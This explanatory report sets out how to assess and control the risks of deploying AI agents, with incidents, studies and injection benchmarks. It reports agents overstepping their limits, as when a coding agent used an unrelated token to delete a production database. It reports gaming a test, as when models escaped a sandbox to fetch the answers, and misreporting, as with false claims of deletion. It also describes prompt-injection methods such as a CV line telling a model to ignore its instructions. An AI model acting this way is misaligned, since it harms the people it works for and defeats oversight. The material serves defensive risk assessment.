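# Risk assessment and controls for deploying AI agents

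## AI agents, risk and residual risk: the basic terms

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. A chatbot returns text for a person to use, while an agent can edit a file, update a customer record or make a payment. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, resolve IT requests and draft reports. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, whether it built the agent or bought it. Production means the live systems, data and customers that the deployer depends on, as opposed to a test environment. Before putting an agent into production, the deployer has to identify what could go wrong, choose which safeguards to require, and decide whether it can accept the risk that remains.

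Two guidance documents from 2026 deal directly with that decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is a guide for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA launched it in January and revised it, as version 1.5, in May and June. It covers how to assess and limit risks beforehand, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and prepare end users to use agents responsibly.

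The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is stricter than Singapore's framework, which includes a case study of an agent that runs a company's monthly payroll.

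### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. The other components are software and settings. Instructions describe, in ordinary language, the agent's role and what it may and may not do. Memory holds information from earlier in the task or from previous sessions. Tools connect the model to other systems, such as a file store, a database or a payment service. Controls limit what the agent can do. IMDA lists those most relevant to agents as access controls, which restrict what an agent can see, use or change; guardrails, which check its behaviour before, during or after an action; and requirements for human approval. Logs record actions and decisions, so that people can monitor the agent and later reconstruct what happened. IMDA added controls and logs to its list of core components only in version 1.5 of its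 framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Engineers often call the software around the model the harness, but definitions vary. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) applies the word to all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and keeps track of its work, while Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) applies it only to the instructions and guardrails. The wider sense is more useful here.

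In an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works through a task, and the same cycle fits this example. The harness first assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of the available tools and the employee's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a tool that reads the first receipt photo. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model then requests a tool that enters the amount and the vendor in the expense system.

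Then a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, and the expense system flags it. That notice is added to the prompt like any other result. The prompt doesn't include the cap, so the model pauses and requests the employee's permission to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Once the employee agrees, it reads the policy, adjusts its plan and continues until no receipts remain, then ends the cycle with a closing message. The agent may keep the cap in memory for next month's trip. The logs contain each tool request, each result and the employee's approval.

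The model only produces a request, which ordinary software can then carry out in the expense system or reject. Suppose the company wants employees to confirm every claim before it is submitted. It can write that rule into the model's instructions, but the rule then holds only as far as the model follows it. This is a model-based control, a safeguard that depends on an AI model's judgement. The company can instead set the expense system to reject any claim that lacks a confirmation. This is a deterministic control, a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model.

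### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same model can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA separates this difference into two dimensions. One is action-space, the range of actions an agent can take, which is set by its tools and its permissions on them. An agent may work only in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), or it may also have access to the organisation's internal systems, or to outside services as well. Its permissions may let it only read from a system or also write to it.

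Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, without instructions or approval at each step. It depends on how closely the instructions prescribe a procedure and on how much a person takes part. It ranges from agents that need a person's approval for every action to agents that work alone, with people perhaps auditing the record afterwards. Most practical choices lie in between. For example, a person might approve each significant step, such as writing to a database, or only the critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount.

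IMDA illustrates the four combinations with a software-engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees file directories but needs approval to read a particular file; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and modifies files, but only with human approval at each step, by a fixed procedure, or both |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose problems; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

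An agent that is allowed to read any file but change none can trace a fault through the codebase in any order, and the worst it can do directly is give a wrong diagnosis or show someone a file they should not see. An agent that modifies files with approval at each step could do serious damage, which the person approving the steps can prevent only if they read what they approve.

Broadly, an agent's action-space determines how bad a failure can be, and its autonomy determines how likely one is. The division is not clean, since web access expands what an agent can do and also makes failure more likely by exposing the agent to text written by strangers. A deployer also can't always determine the action-space from a list of tools. A computer-use agent, whose main tool is a desktop and a browser, can do anything a person could do there by clicking and typing, so in practice the permissions of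 the account it uses set the limits on its actions.

### Risk as likelihood and impact

IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood (the probability that a harm occurs) and impact (its severity if it does). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a fuller definition, which comes from the engineering of hazardous plants. In it, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a table in which each line gives a scenario, its probability and its loss.

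A scenario describes a sequence of events through which an agent's use leads to a particular harm. For example, a supplier's invoice contains hidden text that leads the agent to change the supplier's bank details, and the next payment goes to a thief. "Someone might hack the agent" is too vague to count as a scenario.

A hazard, by contrast, is a source of danger, however likely the harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries great risk in a rowboat but little in the liner Queen Elizabeth. A payment tool is also a hazard. Its risk depends on how much money the agent can move with it, who can influence the agent, and what safeguards are in place.

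The simplest way to turn the table into a number is to multiply each scenario's probability by its loss and add up the results:

Expected loss = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + … + (pₙ × dₙ)

Here p is the probability of a scenario within a year and d is the loss it would cause, so the result is in euros per year, the unit used in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this use of "risk" entered risk analysis with the influential 1975 Reactor Safety Study and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

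The sum combines different scenarios into one figure, but it doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. In an invented example, an expense agent can also pay out money. In one scenario, it reimburses a batch of claims twice, with a probability of 40% a year and a loss of €5,000. In another, an attacker tricks it into paying out €2 million, with a probability of 0.1% a year. Each scenario contributes €2,000, so the expected loss is €4,000 a year. Yet no year would cost €4,000. Most years would cost nothing, many would cost €5,000, and a very rare one would cost €2 million, which could bankrupt a small company.

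Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and to keep the whole curve, which shows the chance of losing at least any given amount. For the expense agent, the chance of losing €5,000 or more is about 40% and the chance of losing €2 million is 0.1%. A deployer who sees both figures will rightly treat the two scenarios differently.

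The sum also requires all damage to be measured in a common unit, such as money. Leaked medical records and a wrongly rejected job applicant have no obvious price, and Kaplan and Garrick allow an analyst to keep different types of damage separate. The probabilities can also be uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert's estimate of the failure rate for a new type of component is far less certain than the rate for one with a long, well-documented history, and it needs continual updating. Estimates for a newly built agent are similarly uncertain. Kaplan and Garrick would still have the analyst write them down, because they treat a probability as a statement of how confident someone is, which a person can give even with little data.

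The table's incompleteness is harder to repair, because the sum includes only the scenarios that somebody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a last line for "other", with its own probability. They also point out that every alternative has the same gap, including doing nothing. For example, a company that keeps paying invoices by hand also faces scenarios that nobody has listed.

### Inherent risk, controls and residual risk

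Inherent risk is the risk of a use before any controls are applied. A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a scenario. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

In the invented example, the inherent risk is the pair of scenarios as first described. Suppose the company adds a check for duplicate claims, which cuts the probability of double payment from 40% to 10%. It also caps total payments from the agent's account at €10,000 until a person resets it. The cap doesn't change the likelihood of the attack, but it cuts the largest loss from €2 million to €10,000. The expected loss falls from €4,000 a year to €510, and the company no longer faces a loss that could put it out of business. These results assume that the check and the cap work as described.

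An assessor has to distinguish inherent risk from the effect of controls. If the description of the use says that the agent has read-only access, the inherent rating already reflects that limit, and crediting read-only access as a control would count it twice.

Some measures remove a hazard instead of reducing the risk it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that replaces its flammable materials with non-flammable ones, rather than keeping them and installing fire extinguishers. Safety engineers prefer the replacement because a hazard that remains can cause harm in ways nobody foresaw. Similarly, an expense agent with no payment tool can only prepare payments for a person to make, though it can still prepare a wrong one.

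Controls reduce risk but don't eliminate it, so the deployer must decide how much residual risk is acceptable. Risk tolerance is the level of residual risk an organisation is willing to accept for a given use. It varies by organisation and by use. For example, a bank might accept an agent that occasionally misfiles an internal memo but reject one that misdirects a customer's money just as often.

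### Who is who, and why testing the model is not enough

Several parties are usually involved with one agent. The model developer trains the model. The system provider, or app developer, builds it into an agent by adding instructions, tools and controls. The deployer puts the agent to use, and end users interact with it as employees or customers. IMDA also includes platform providers and the suppliers of individual tools. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a company that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer.

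Safeguards provided by one of these parties may not cover tools supplied by another. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, so tools that a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own guardrails. A deployer that connects a third-party tool to a product described as "sandboxed" may therefore have less protection than it expects.

In Singapore, compliance with the government's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations that deploy AI agents remain legally accountable for what those agents do (Bird & Bird, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). A senior minister of state told parliament on 7 October that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government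 reviewing safeguards*).

A developer's safety tests are not enough for a deployer to judge risk, because the size and probability of losses also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. For example, tests might show that prompt injection (text planted in what an agent reads, which causes it to follow an attacker's instructions) succeeds against a model once in a thousand attempts. If the model's only tool reads a public web page and its task is to report a shop's opening hours, a failure means that somebody turns up when the shop is closed. If the same model can pay invoices, the same failure sends money to a thief, and attempts will probably become more frequent because there is something to steal.

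Anthropic warns its customers that good training alone does not protect a model, because attackers can also take advantage of a badly set-up harness, a tool with too many permissions or an environment left open to them. It urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they grant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly hold that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. Unlike Anthropic, they have no commercial interest in sharing responsibility with customers.

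The developer's results still matter, because a model that better resists manipulation makes some scenarios less likely wherever it runs. But these results are hard to compare. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agent systems' resistance to prompt injection, and that each company used its own methods without independent verification.

Risk also depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was perfectly safe, because he did not know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. A model developer knows how its model behaved in testing but does not know that one customer's agent uses an account that can approve payments. Although the customer can ask for the test results, the developer cannot inspect every customer's accounts.

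## How AI agents cause harm

Harm from AI agents can begin with an attacker or with an ordinary task that goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies cover both in five categories of risk: privilege (the agent's access rights), design and configuration (how the deployer set it up), behaviour (what it does with a task), structure (how it connects to other systems), and accountability (whether anyone could later reconstruct its actions).

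### The five categories

Privilege risk arises when an agent has more access than its task needs. The agencies give the hypothetical example of an organisation whose agent approves purchases and corresponds with vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without any check. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments. The organisation discovers the fraud late because the logs show a trusted agent using rights it really has, and no alarm goes off.

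In this pattern, which security engineers call a confused deputy, a program uses its extensive rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The attacker doesn't have to break into the payment system, because the agent is allowed to approve payments and the system checks only for that permission. Stealing an agent's credentials has a similar effect. Agents identify themselves to other software with keys or tokens, which work like passwords, so anyone who steals one can act in the agent's name.

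Design and configuration risk comes from how the deployer puts the system together. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another supplier's scheduling component without a thorough review and grants it broad access at start-up. The system checks authorisation once and then reuses the result. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent uses the earlier approval to call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. The agent is poorly isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them.

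Behaviour risk concerns what an agent does to complete its task. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. This is called specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes a real case that came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company outside the test, to retrieve the test answers.

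The agencies also describe an agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access to the logs and nothing checks whether the person asking belongs to the IT group.

Structural risk arises from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems, and it can cause failures that no single bug explains. Suppose one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third acts. A small flaw in their coordination makes them replan repeatedly and pass unclear subtasks back and forth, until the traffic strains the system. Some calls fail, an agent invents the missing output, and the next agent treats it as true. One of them then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, whose instructions spread to the others.

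Accountability risk makes an error harder to correct, rather than causing it. For example, several agents may together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Because each made a limited decision and the logs are scattered, nobody can determine which component was at fault. The organisation then can't correct the cause, and the error may recur. Running the task again may not reveal the fault, since an agent can respond differently to an identical prompt.

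The categories overlap. The procurement scenario appears under privilege, but it also involves a one-time permission review (configuration), unchecked trust between agents (structure) and misleading logs (accountability). An assessor who files it under one heading could easily miss the other faults, so the categories are more useful as questions to ask about each deployment.

### Incidents without an attacker

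The best-documented accidents of 2026 involve coding agents that deleted data. In a well-known earlier case from July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a user's database and, according to the user in Fortune (2025), gave a wrong account of what it had done.

PocketOS is a start-up that makes software car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its production database was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The founder published an account while the data was still missing (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the company that hosted the database, also published one (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

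The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token also authorised deletions. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single command, and the volume turned out to hold the production data.

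Several barriers were missing. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately and without asking for confirmation, although a deletion made on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The deletion also removed the volume's backups. The agent had written rules, including one against destructive commands in git (a version-control system) unless the user asked for them. Crane counts that rule as a safeguard that failed, but read literally, it didn't cover a deletion at Railway.

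The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and, according to Abdelwahab, now delays all such deletions by 48 hours.

Crane and Abdelwahab agree on what the agent did but not on how much Railway was to blame. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate off-site copies, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Each company had a commercial interest in its version,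 but the recovery supports Railway's account of the backups.

Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, when asked, so it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted than the logged command is of what it did.

In July, another agent treated a live database as a disposable one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), in Russian, is the fullest report. While reworking a personal website that compares software tools, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let the agent run commands and repair the database's structure and content by itself.

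The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, which the software empties and rebuilds, and the agent supplied the address of the live database instead. The site lost all 22 tables, including those with users, reviews and nearly 130 entries on tools. It had no separate test database for the agent, no read-only account and no confirmation step. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let this command through, because its name contains only "diff".

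The agent then stopped, checked the damage and reported it. Backups and other sources supplied much of the lost content, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site. This whole account depends on one developer's Reddit post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports, but one is the post itself and another dates the event to early August, after Antipov had already written about it. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone has confirmed the story.

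A third developer lost data after rejecting the agent's advice. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online community DataTalks.Club, wanted a second website to share the community's cloud infrastructure. Claude advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. During the move, a file that tracked the existing infrastructure was missing, so Grigorev supplied it and expected the agent to use it to repair the setup. Instead, The Blaze reports, the agent announced a "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything the file tracks. The command deleted two and a half years of records and the recovery snapshots, though Tom's Hardware describes "a happy ending of sorts". Users can set Claude Code to ask permission before it acts, but some let it work alone to save time (Fortune, 2026). Grigorev told Fortune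 that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes.

### How errors compound

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the task needs all n steps, then:

Chance of completing the task = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete 50 steps in 95% of attempts, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

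The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing corrects an error. Checking and retrying can raise the success rate considerably. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work, and gives the agent one more attempt with the same 99% chance of success. The success rate per step rises to 0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99), or about 99.9%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. Programming often allows this kind of correction. When a program fails its tests, the agent can easily edit the code and rerun the tests.

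The benefit disappears if the check can't detect the error, if the agent repeats the same mistake, or if the first attempt does lasting damage. All three apply to PocketOS. No check compared the volume with the environment the agent was supposed to work in, a second attempt based on the same assumption would have produced the same command, and retrying would not have restored the database.

Retrying can also cause harm. If an expense agent sends a payment, receives no confirmation and sends it again, the company may pay twice. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer whom TechTarget interviewed, warns that an agent can compound one wrong decision with further actions based on it. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. The agent in the July case stopped only after the tables were gone.

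A failed task isn't always harmful. Many of the 40% of tasks that fail in the first calculation might result in nothing worse than an unfinished report. The risk depends on which steps can do damage, which an overall success rate doesn't show.

### Agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to make agents fail, unlike the people affected by the deletions above. They ran six agents on isolated virtual machines, using Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The agents had memory, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat platform. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and many tried to break them.

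The study documents eleven main cases. Ten are failures, one of which occurred after the two weeks. The remaining case is a success, in which one agent taught another to download research papers.

Half of the failures involved confusion over whom an agent should obey or what it could disclose. One agent gave a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine, to a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to give a researcher the social security number in an email, but sent the whole email, number included, when the researcher asked for that. A researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent compared user IDs and refused to cooperate in the existing channel, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access. Another researcher later used the same trick to get the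 agent to email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person.

The fifth case was a slow form of prompt injection. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to the document in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" with instructions for the agent. The agent then pressured other agents to shut down. When the researcher added a list of banned members, the agent removed people from the server.

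Two agents responded far out of proportion to the problem. One had agreed to keep a stranger's secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it. With the stranger's approval, but not its owner's, the agent wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. In the other case, a researcher complained, legitimately, that an agent had published his name without permission. He rejected each remedy as inadequate until the agent had erased names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. The agent reversed its decision to leave after one message from its owner.

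Other cases consumed resources or interrupted work. Two agents told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A stranger overwhelmed an agent's email server by sending about ten emails with large attachments. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when researchers asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The model provider's service caused that failure, which required no hostile user.

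The false report of a deleted secret matters for the calculation above because a check that relies only on the agent's own statement that it succeeded will miss errors of this kind.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example, rather than estimate how often agents fail. Failure was also more likely because the software was at an early stage and the agents had far more freedom than a careful deployer would allow. The agents resisted some attacks, including instructions hidden in images and in encoded text, and the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Deployers can therefore use the study to identify failure scenarios, but they need controlled tests to measure how often those failures occur.

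### What incident reports can show

Incident collections are also useful mainly for learning how harm happens. From the PocketOS case, a deployer can learn that an agent may find and use a token nobody meant to give it, and can search its own files for such tokens. That lesson doesn't depend on how often this has happened.

The details need checking, however. In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim, which came from unnamed sources who alleged that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the edit. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). It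 then investigated and concluded that human error was the cause and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

No public account establishes that an agent was involved, or what task it had. It is clearer that the edit was deleted, the backup failed, and TV4 postponed the series from November to 2027 so that it could be recut from the surviving raw footage. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but its investigation is better evidence than an anonymous allegation. An assessor can leave the case out of any list of agent incidents and still learn from the failed backup.

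Accounts of incidents can contain errors even when the main facts are known. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) correctly reports the recovery but wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* repeats a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, which cannot be checked because the Reddit post behind it no longer exists.

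Even accurate incident reports cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs ended without harm. Ten deletions would alarm most businesses if they occurred in ten thousand runs, but would be an excellent safety record over a billion. Reporting is also selective, because a lost database attracts attention, while a company may never notice a wrong figure in a customer record or may prefer not to publicise it.

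Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The article cites the count as evidence that such behaviour is increasing, but the count could also rise because more people use agents or because more users post about what went wrong. Counts from security vendors may also be biased, because the vendor may sell a remedy. A deployer should use such counts to find the original reports, and then check whether the same sequence of events could occur in its own systems.

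## Why risk can be reduced but not eliminated

Controls can make an AI agent much safer, but no combination of them brings the risk of a useful agent in production to zero. The argument for this has five premises:

1. A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.
2. An agent is useful because it holds authority and reads material that other people wrote.
3. No finite set of tests covers an open-ended range of situations.
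4. Tightly connected systems fail through interactions that nobody listed.
5. Models, tools and attackers change after the deployer approves the agent.

The first two explain why attacks on agents work. The rest apply just as much to accidents, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

### Instructions and data

The first premise is easiest to understand by comparison with an older attack, SQL injection. An attacker types SQL, the language of database commands, into a field meant for something else, such as a customer's name. A carelessly built website pastes the field's contents into its own command, and the database runs the result. The attacker may then be able to read or change every record.

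Programmers solved this problem with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats whatever fills the gap as a value to look up, however it is worded and even if it is written in SQL.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then gives it the CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process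 separates the recruiter's instruction from the text of the CV.

Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to prioritize its real instructions, or scan the CV for suspicious text. All three help, but David C describes them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. A label is more text, which the model has learned to respect most of the time, whereas a database doesn't rely on learning to handle a parameter correctly. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

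The procurement agent in the agencies' scenario was a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Engineers can usually repair that fault in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit what a successful attack can achieve. They should assume that the attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow. He also fears that attacks on language models will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases, and took a decade of breaches to become rare.

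He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection, but his argument concerns current models, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart. The lack of that separation does not determine how often agents follow planted instructions, which has to be measured. People lack it too, and companies still employ clerks even though a clerk may believe a forged email from the boss.

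### How often injection succeeds

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives injection rates under several conditions. Each rate is the share of attempts in which the agent followed the planted instruction.

| Test | Conditions | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
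| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

The safeguards in most rows are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

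The same model's attack success rate is 0.1% or 57%, depending largely on the attacker. The lower figure comes from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which replays attacks that people devised for public competitions. The higher figure comes from coding tests in which the attacker is software that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios themselves. Anthropic calls this setup highly permissive, since real attackers don't know the system they face and risk detection each time they try, so the 57% is not a forecast for a company's coding agent. The 0.1% isn't one either, because a model can resist every familiar attack and still fail against a new one. Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and cites research which found that attackers who adapt to published defences can defeat them.

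Against the stronger coding attacker, probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. Probes therefore help a lot against a single mass-mailed attack but little against an attacker who keeps trying, unless somebody notices the failed attempts.

Older results follow a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last figure would be above 99%. It is lower probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and quickly succeed in others, so an average rate can understate the risk in the weakest scenarios. For an Anthropic model released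 in February 2026, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards.

Comparisons between developers are less reliable. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published these figures and benefits from them. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 showed few failures when an attack came directly through the chat and more when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in June 2026 and found that the developers had used different tests.

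Even the same model's score can differ between reports. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the Fable 5.1 card, the figure for Opus 5 is 4.8%. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic changed the safety settings used when outsiders test its models.

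The Decoder reports that Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But the stronger coding attacker later succeeded against Opus 5 in 91% of attempts without probes and 18% with them. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic describes prevention as one of its highest priorities and is still adding safeguards, which suggests that it doesn't consider the problem solved either.

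Newer models have continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes a similar gain for the cheaper Haiku 5.5. The evidence therefore supports a modest form of the first premise. Developers can make injection rare under many conditions, but nobody has shown that a model will always distinguish instructions from data.

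### Authority and other people's text

An injected instruction does harm only if the agent can act on it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose public competition supplied attacks for the Gray Swan benchmark, trace the exposure to the emails, documents and code repositories that agents process, but agents are useful because they process this material. An assistant that summarises an inbox has to read what strangers send. If it can also forward messages, hidden text in one email could make it pass on a month of internal correspondence. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes with no extra work.

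A deployer can reduce risk by limiting the outside material an agent reads or the privileges it has. Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, suggested a rule, which David C recommends, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose material it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the payment system. But the rule would also interfere with an invoice agent's job, because suppliers' invoices come from outside too and the agent is meant to pay them.

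The second premise is therefore a matter of degree. An agent that can search the company's own manuals but cannot change anything has little authority and reads text from few outside authors. These limits keep its risk low, but they also restrict how much work it can take over.

### Situations nobody tested

A developer or deployer can test an agent in many situations, but the number of possible situations grows quickly. A hypothetical agent that can choose any of ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of tool choices. Testing each sequence once, at a million tests per second, would take about three million years, even without counting differences in the text the agent reads along the way.

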